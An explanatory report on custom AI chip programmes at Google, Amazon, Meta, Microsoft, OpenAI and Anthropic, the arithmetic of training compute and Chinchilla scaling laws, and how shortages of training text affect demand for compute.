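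A company planning a chip can bet fairly safely on matrix multiplication, partly because its own researchers will develop models that suit the hardware. Betting on details such as the amount of memory or the kind of network is riskier. Microsoft reportedly designed its first AI chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and Tom's Hardware reports that the chip never ran production AI services at scale.

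### What Broadcom and Marvell do

Few AI companies can develop a chip entirely on their own. The customer usually chooses the architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the arithmetic units and memories. A design partner turns this into a physical layout, adds circuits for connecting chips and memory, and manages packaging and manufacturing. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of this market, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC makes nearly all the resulting chips.

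Broadcom has worked on TPUs since 2014. It now has six customers for custom AI chips, and Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) describes a strategy of serving only companies that develop frontier models. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and to $230 billion in 2028.

Because there are so few design partners, a company that wants to avoid Nvidia's margin may pay a large one to Broadcom instead. Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75% in the quarter to August, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Broadcom Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings* (2026). That figure includes Broadcom's software business, and AI chips lower it.

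Google has a second partner, the Taiwanese company MediaTek, for one of its two eighth-generation chips. This should help Google negotiate, but a new partner can take longer to deliver. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that Broadcom was already shipping its version, the TPU v8i, although MediaTek had started on the v8t earlier. In April, Google signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom for future generations.

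### The main programmes in late 2026

The scale of these programmes varies widely, and the companies report it in different units.

| Company | Latest chips | Design partners | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood, TPU v8i and v8t | Broadcom, MediaTek | About 800,000 TPUs from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3, Trainium3SR | Marvell, Alchip | More than 1 million Trainium chips by December 2025 |
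| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Marvell | Far fewer chips than Google or Amazon |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Broadcom | 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 |
| Anthropic | In development | Reportedly Broadcom | Reportedly about 200,000 chips in the first run |

Google's programme is the oldest and probably the largest. Somala and You estimate that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% from the second quarter to the third, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are also more powerful. The estimates are uncertain because Google doesn't publish its TPU numbers.

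Amazon develops Trainium at Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought in 2015. At its conference in December 2026, Amazon presented the Trainium3SR, which keeps the model in SRAM instead of HBM and handles only the decode phase, while ordinary Trainium3 chips process the prompt. Amazon says the combination speeds up its language model Ergo from just over 400 to as much as 2,200 tokens per second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026).

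Amazon now expects to release its next general chip, Trainium4, in the second half of 2027, later than the late 2026 or early 2027 date that Tom's Hardware gave. Amazon has also raised the chip's target speed for 4-bit arithmetic from six times Trainium3's to ten times. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports that Amazon attributes part of the improvement to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments and made a key training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. One customer, the AI company Odyssey, said it got 3.5 times the performance per dollar by training on Trainium3, but MarketBeat does not say which chips it compared.

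Meta uses its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, where recommending posts and adverts is a huge, steady workload. It plans a new chip roughly every six months through 2027. This schedule lets Meta adapt its chips quickly as its models change, but gives it less time to recover the fixed cost of each design. Meta still relies on Nvidia for training its most advanced models.

Microsoft deployed Maia 200 in January 2026, about six months late. OpenAI, which uses Microsoft's data centres, had asked for design changes that made the chip unstable in simulations, and staff turnover added to the delay. Microsoft claims the chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. At the pace Epoch AI measured, performance per dollar ordinarily improves by that much in about a year, so the delay may have erased about half of the chip's lead.

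OpenAI began receiving Jalapeño this summer. Tan says that it can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU and outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell on inference. He is selling the chip, and his claim is about the work it was designed for. But at OpenAI's scale, even a far smaller advantage would make the chip worthwhile. Tan's forecast of $350 billion in AI chip sales for about 30 gigawatts implies about $12 billion per gigawatt, or $15 billion for the capacity OpenAI plans for 2027. Saving about 3% of that would cover a fixed cost of $500 million.

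Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was developing a chip alongside its future models. Its team has only 15 people, who already use the company's Claude models for design work, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026). According to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*, Broadcom is doing the design work, Samsung may manufacture the chip, and the first run will be about 200,000 chips. Custom AI chip projects usually run to millions of units, but the report says Anthropic is still testing whether the new hardware and infrastructure are workable. With a fixed cost of $500 million, Anthropic would need to save $2,500 on each of the 200,000 chips to break even.

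Some projects have failed. Tesla spent years developing Dojo, a training computer with its own unusual chip, and disbanded the team in August 2025. About 20 engineers left to start another company, and Tesla now uses Nvidia hardware for training while it develops chips for inference. Intel tried to sell a specialised AI chip, Gaudi 3, to other companies, but the chip's software was immature, and in 2024 Intel cut its shipment goals by more than 30%.

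### Selling chips to competitors

Google built TPUs for its own services and later rented them out through its cloud. It now also sells complete TPU systems, including to companies whose AI models compete with its own. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwoods to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of TPU v8i in 2027, which would make Anthropic its largest customer for custom AI chips. According to Mint, OpenAI also intends to buy chips from Google.

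Amazon also designs its own chips. By October 2025, about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, and OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Outside sales spread the fixed cost over more chips and bring in revenue, but they also give competitors access to the same hardware. A buyer such as Anthropic can already get TPUs and Trainium chips without paying to design them, so its own chip has to beat these as well as Nvidia's GPUs. It is therefore likely to save less per chip than Google, whose first alternative was a GPU that Nvidia had not designed for neural networks.

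### The case for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's main argument for general-purpose chips is that it can spread the cost of one design over thousands of customers. Each customer gets a chip that runs almost any model and can move it between training, inference and research. Most AI developers have also built their programs around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so they can use a new GPU with little extra work. For anyone who needs fewer chips than the break-even volume, buying or renting GPUs is the obvious choice.

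Even companies with successful custom chips keep buying GPUs. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to install 2 million more over the next two years. Amazon also says it installs an AI chip of some kind every 14 seconds, according to *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck). At that rate, it would install about 2.25 million chips a year, and Nvidia would supply a little under half of them. Many of Amazon's cloud customers want Nvidia hardware because their software already runs on it.

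Nvidia's chips also keep improving. Goldstuck reports that Amazon's new Vera Rubin servers have 2.5 times the inference performance of the previous Nvidia generation and nearly twice the training performance. A custom chip that matched the old generation would have 40% of the new generation's inference performance, although the new generation may also cost more.

Nvidia could also cut its prices. In the earlier example, a custom chip with 80% of the bought chip's performance saved $15,000 per unit. If the seller lowered its price from $40,000 to $25,000, the saving would disappear and the project could never recover its fixed cost. So far, strong demand has given Nvidia little reason to cut prices. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% in May 2026, but also cited a forecast that shipments would grow 44.6% in 2026 for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs on general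 sale.

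## How larger datasets and models multiply the computation needed

A company that plans its own chip has to forecast how many it will need. For training, the forecast starts from a simple rule about the arithmetic a language model takes:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

### Where the six operations come from

In the earlier example of a layer, a weight of 2 connected the third input to output A. When that input is 3, applying the weight means multiplying 3 by 2 and adding the result to A's total. This is one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. Running a finished model, called inference, requires only this step for each weight and token, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

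In training, this forward pass is only the start. The program then works backwards through the layers, from the error in the prediction to the weights that caused it. Suppose it has already found that raising output A by a tiny amount would raise the error by 0.1 times that amount. For the weight of 2, it now needs two more results:

- The weight's effect on the error is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The program adds this to the effects it found for other tokens and uses the total to correct the weight.
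- The third input's effect on the error, as far as it runs through this weight, is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The program adds this to the effect that runs through output B, and the layer before needs the sum for its own corrections.

The backward pass computes two results, each with one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The backward pass therefore takes four operations, and the forward pass's two bring the whole step to six. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same count for whole matrices.

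For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. An H100's peak rate in a 16-bit format is about 1,000 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. At 40% of that peak, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Training therefore takes about 17,000 chip-days, such as 17 days on 1,000 chips.

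Doubling the amount of text doubles the computation. If the developer also doubles the size of the model to make good use of the text, the computation quadruples, to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations or 68,000 chip-days.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only multiplications by weights and leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with each other. By the textbook's formula, this arithmetic adds a fraction equal to the text's length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token as it passes between layers. A 70-billion-parameter model might have a width of 8,192. Comparing tokens then adds 3% for texts of 2,000 tokens and doubles the total at about 65,000. At 262,000 tokens, the length in Epoch AI's test case for agents, comparing tokens takes four times as many operations as everything else.

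For mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count, meaning those that a given token uses. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all one trillion parameters would give a figure 31 times too high.

Limited memory can also add operations. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing every intermediate result from a 64-layer model for a batch of 4 million tokens would take 84 terabytes. Training programs therefore discard many of these results and recalculate them in the backward pass. A program that repeated the entire forward pass would need eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

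The rule is accurate for short texts and ordinary models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations one by one for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals ranged from 1% below the rule's estimates to 10% above them.

### How researchers found the scaling laws

The rule gives the computation a training run needs, but not how good the resulting model will be. To measure how much additional data helps, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger parts of the same datasets (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). The error followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in data reduced it by the same factor.

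For speech recognition, the exponent was about −0.3, so ten times as much recorded speech halved the error. The weakest exponent was −0.07. With that exponent, ten times the data removes only 15% of the error, and halving it takes about 20,000 times the data.

Error kept falling with more data only if the model also grew. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. Across the tasks, the best model size grew at least as fast as the square root of the amount of data, but more slowly than the data itself. Ten times the data therefore required a model 3 to 10 times as large. If the arithmetic for each example grows in proportion to the parameters, that means 30 to 100 times the computation. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent relating error to the amount of data.

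Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended this to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and popularised the six-operations rule. They measured a model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when neither data nor computation was the limit.

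"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also concluded that most of a growing computing budget should go into larger models rather than more training text. With ten times the computation, it recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly did this. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

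Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. In one experiment, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of different sizes on each. Within a given budget, a smaller model could process more text. For every budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, and this best size grew roughly with the square root of the budget. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at the same rate.

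The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training took about as much computation. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also needs only a quarter of the arithmetic to generate each token. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task, although two models are a small sample and the team had also changed a few other details of the training.

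Researchers have since worked out why the 2020 study reached a different conclusion. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that it used the same schedule of step sizes for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later explanations, including one that attributes much of the gap to parameters the 2020 study didn't count. These parameters convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. The 2025 paper also tested the Chinchilla result under changes to the method and confirmed it.

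### Why parameters and tokens should grow together

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as the dataset grows. Experiments determine the five constants.

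With a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the model term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Combining this with the six-operations rule shows that the best number of parameters, N, is proportional to the computing budget raised to the power β / (α + β), and the best number of tokens, D, is proportional to the budget raised to the power α / (α + β). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, so 100 times the computation is best used with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens.

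The published constants did not quite fit this picture. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with its other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too much. The claimed precision was also implausible, since it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit is:

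loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Under the fitted formula, the best number of parameters grows as computation to the power 0.51 and the best number of tokens as computation to the power 0.49, with a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies the formula to three combinations of parameters and tokens that each use Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
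|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |

The differences in loss are small, but even a small reduction takes much more computation. With the best split, ten times the computation removes only about a third of the loss above 1.8172. A balanced run could therefore match either of the other two with about half the operations.

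The constants depend on the data and the type of model and remain hard to determine. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the method is still widely used even though researchers choose the starting points for the fitting program by rules of thumb. The ratio of 20 is better supported than any single constant because several methods give the same ratio.

### Why developers train beyond the optimum

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer also has to pay for inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimise the total:

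total operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × inference tokens

A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more text. Training the smaller model takes more computation, but each token it later handles takes less. The table uses the corrected formula to compare three models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla. The last three columns give the total operations, in units of 10²³, if users send and receive 1, 10 or 100 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime.

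| Parameters | Training tokens | Training alone | With 1 trillion | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 78 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more computation to train but 70 billion fewer operations per token in use, so its total computation is lower after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. At 100 trillion tokens, the smallest model needs 40% of the total computation of the largest, even though it takes more than three times as much to train.

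Sardana and colleagues found smaller savings for less heavily used models. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can save 17% of the total computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data saves 28%. They used the original constants, so the percentages would change with the corrected ones.

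The row for the 20-billion-parameter model probably understates the training data needed. It assumes about 800 training tokens per parameter, far more than in most of the experiments behind the formula. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models with ratios from 10 to 10,000 and found that the loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict. The 20-billion-parameter model would therefore need more than 16 trillion tokens to catch up.

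Operation counts also understate the advantage of small models during inference, because a smaller dense model has fewer weights to read from memory. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, advises developers to decide first how much inference may cost, then train the largest model within that limit on as many tokens as they can. This advice has become more relevant as use has grown. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

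A developer has to choose a model's size before knowing how many people will use it. If the model fails, the extra training is wasted. A research model that few people will use should stay close to 20 training tokens per parameter.

### How fast datasets, models and training runs have grown

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% range for annual growth is 4-fold to 6-fold. Training runs have become roughly 10,000 times as large over the period.

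Epoch AI estimates, using data that go back to 2010, that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Recent growth looks slower. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, the number of training tokens rose from 300 billion to 36 trillion, or about 2.6-fold a year.

Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in data suggests that active parameters grow 1.4-fold to 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the two trends cover different sets of models and some training now uses practice on tasks rather than more text. Total parameters can grow much faster than active ones in mixture-of-experts models.

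The table shows some models whose developers have disclosed enough to apply the six-operations rule.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
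| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio in the newest models. Part of this increase comes from the switch to mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, for example, has only 15.5 tokens per parameter when all its parameters are counted, slightly below the Chinchilla ratio. That ratio may not apply exactly to such models, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from dense ones. The trend is clearer in dense models. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla.

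The table has no recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because these companies rarely publish parameter counts or dataset sizes. Outsiders have to infer the training computation from other clues. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comment that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" because it rests mainly on comparisons with other models.

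Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. OpenAI could have used such different amounts, but the larger number is more likely an artefact of how it was estimated.

Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI could identify by September 2026. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 850 times as many as Chinchilla. If training computation has kept growing 5-fold a year, developers have since completed much larger runs without disclosing their size.

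### The largest run that a supply of chips allows

A developer usually knows how many chips it will have and then has to choose a model and dataset to suit them. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the run determine the budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, the six-operations rule becomes:

operations = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

The best number of parameters is therefore √(budget / 120), and the best number of tokens is 20 times that. The table assumes 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

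| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Length of run | Operations | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 1.5 million | 90 days | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 trillion | 125 trillion |
| 1.5 million | 270 days | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 10.8 trillion | 216 trillion |

The 1.5 million chips correspond to Colossus 2, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI. At this speed, it could repeat the computation for Grok 4 in about ten days. The last row agrees well with the calculation by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations and 216 trillion tokens. They warned that extrapolating so far from their experiments is very uncertain, and they saw signs in their data that the best models at large budgets might be somewhat smaller.

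Developers can get more computation from the same chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI argues that training runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. One reason is that a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach this limit around 2027. After that, a developer that wants a larger run will need more or faster chips.

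The loss formula can also be used to estimate the value of a faster chip. Doubling the computation lowers the part of the loss above 1.8172 by about 12%, which for Chinchilla is a drop from 0.157 to 0.139. If a new number format doubles a chip's speed but its rounding errors raise the loss by 0.01, the developer still gets a lower loss by training a larger model on more data. Hestness and colleagues made this argument for low-precision hardware in 2017, suggesting that developers could use the extra speed to recover the lost accuracy.

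A company that also has to serve many users may choose a smaller model than the table suggests, and would then need more text to use up the same training budget. If the developer with 100,000 chips limited its model to 100 billion active parameters, it would need about 520 trillion tokens to use up its 90-day budget. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 400 trillion tokens.

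## What happens to demand for compute when text runs short

A shortage of text would reduce demand for chips only if developers had no other good use for them. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens comes from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2022 and updated in 2024. The estimate counts repeated use of the same text, so the stock of distinct text is several times smaller.

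### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a proxy for the part of the web that search engines can reach, and estimated that it contains 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

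*Will we run out of data?* then adjusts the 510 trillion tokens in two ways. Much of the web is too poor to learn from, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of it. That leaves about 100 trillion tokens of good text if 20% is usable. A model can also train on the same text several times, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. Multiplying by 3 gives about 300 trillion tokens, the central estimate in Epoch AI's summary of the paper, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 400 trillion is the paper's projection of the stock in the year when training would use it up.

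The paper estimates demand for text by averaging two projections. One starts with datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and extends their past growth of 2.4 times a year. The other calculates dataset size from a forecast of training computation, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The average reaches the limit in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The limit comes sooner if developers train smaller models on more text to save on inference. With five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, it comes in 2027, and with a hundred times, it would have come in 2025.

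### The forecast in late 2026

The early end of that range has arrived, and no developer has disclosed a training run close to the limit. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, about as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3 a year earlier. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model that emphasizes Korean, gives a total of 12.5 trillion. About 70% of those tokens come from a collection that Nvidia published, and the mixture includes synthetic questions and answers, so the amount of human text is below 12.5 trillion tokens. If the largest datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens, they would now contain about 58 trillion. The leading American developers may well have reached or passed that size, since a run with ten times the computation of Grok 4 would use about 130 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter.

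Using the whole stock of text at that ratio takes about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The Colossus 2 data centre could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ in nine months, so compute would be the limit. At five times the ratio, the run needs 6 × 10²⁷ operations, which Colossus 2 could finish in about four months, and text becomes the limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls compute "effectively unbounded" and data the true constraint, because developers can add chips and train for longer. For the largest runs, the two limits look much closer than that.

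The shortage is more advanced for some kinds of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialised datasets for mathematics, code or less common languages are often far smaller than what a developer has the computing power to train on.

### A larger model on the same text

According to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, has grown about fourfold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the computation should use twice the text. One who can't get that much text can put all the extra computation into a larger model.

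The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to give a rough estimate of how much extra computation helps when it is spent only on parameters. Starting from a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, it compares each increase in computation with the increase that would give the same loss if new text were available.

| Increase in computation, text fixed | Equivalent increase with enough new text |
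|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 24 times |
| 1,000 times | 46 times |
| Unlimited | 82 times |

In *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI also calculates that the gains from more training compute level off at about a hundredfold increase. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond any experiment, and both treat repeated text as new. Still, the first tenfold increase loses little of its benefit, so a developer at the text limit would have good reason to keep buying chips. A model ten times larger also needs ten times as many operations for each token it produces. Developers now save on inference by training small models on a lot of text, and a text shortage would make that harder.

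### Repeating the text

A pass over the whole dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for how much extra epochs are worth:

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)))

R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. The study found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and that adding code to the text can stretch a dataset by another factor of two. Developers adopted its result as a rule of thumb that about four epochs are nearly as good as new text.

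The formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that each extra epoch does more damage than the last, especially in large models. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to extra epochs × parameters / unique tokens.

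They also tested the advice that follows from their full formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla formula recommends 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, while theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

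*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs. With 300 training tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

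Their results also suggest that more computation eventually stops helping. For 500 million unique tokens, they predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, about 43 times the computation of a single compute-optimal epoch. Beyond that, a larger model or more epochs raised the loss within the range they studied. But Lovelace and colleagues trained a 2.2-billion-parameter model with almost eight times as much computation on the same amount of text, and it still beat their smaller runs. The datasets and training methods differ, so the figure of 43 probably applies to one method, not to text in general.

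### Small datasets with ample compute

Several groups have asked how much a model can learn from a small dataset if computation is unlimited. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

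Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to reach the lowest loss with 100 million tokens. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a result that would normally take a billion tokens. The record set that day took about 44 hours on 16 H100s, while a single epoch of the ordinary baseline takes 30 seconds on 8.

| Experiment | Text saved | Computation relative to one epoch |
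|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 2.1-fold | About 1,100 times |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 3.75-fold | About 11,000 times |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 10-fold | About 10,000 times |

For Kim and colleagues, the last column is calculated with the six-operations rule, assuming 16 epochs for each model in the ensemble, and compares the total with training a 10-million-parameter model for one epoch. They measure their savings against a baseline that already repeats its text, so the gains in the table aren't directly comparable. They estimate a 5.17-fold saving with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

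In these results, computation was an inefficient substitute for more text. If the text existed, training a model ten times as large on ten times as much of it would take 100 times the computation, whereas Q Labs needed about 10,000 times. A later record, set on 23 April, took 68 hours on 32 chips, which is more than 30,000 times the baseline computation.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this by training one 300-million-parameter model on text from an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run. Methods that need less compute bring smaller gains. Hiding random words in the input during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, according to Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*.

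Nobody knows how well these methods work with a million times as much text. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Frontier developers, though, wouldn't have enough money or chips for the extreme versions. One compute-optimal epoch over 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations. A run 10,000 times as large would need about 2,000 times the computation Colossus 2 can do in nine months. A data-limited developer could therefore use far more chips than anyone can supply.

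### Synthetic text, images and video

Developers can also have a model write new training text. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes 6 per parameter of the new model. If both models are the same size and the developer keeps all the text, generation adds a third to the computation needed for training. If the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, more than three times as much as training.

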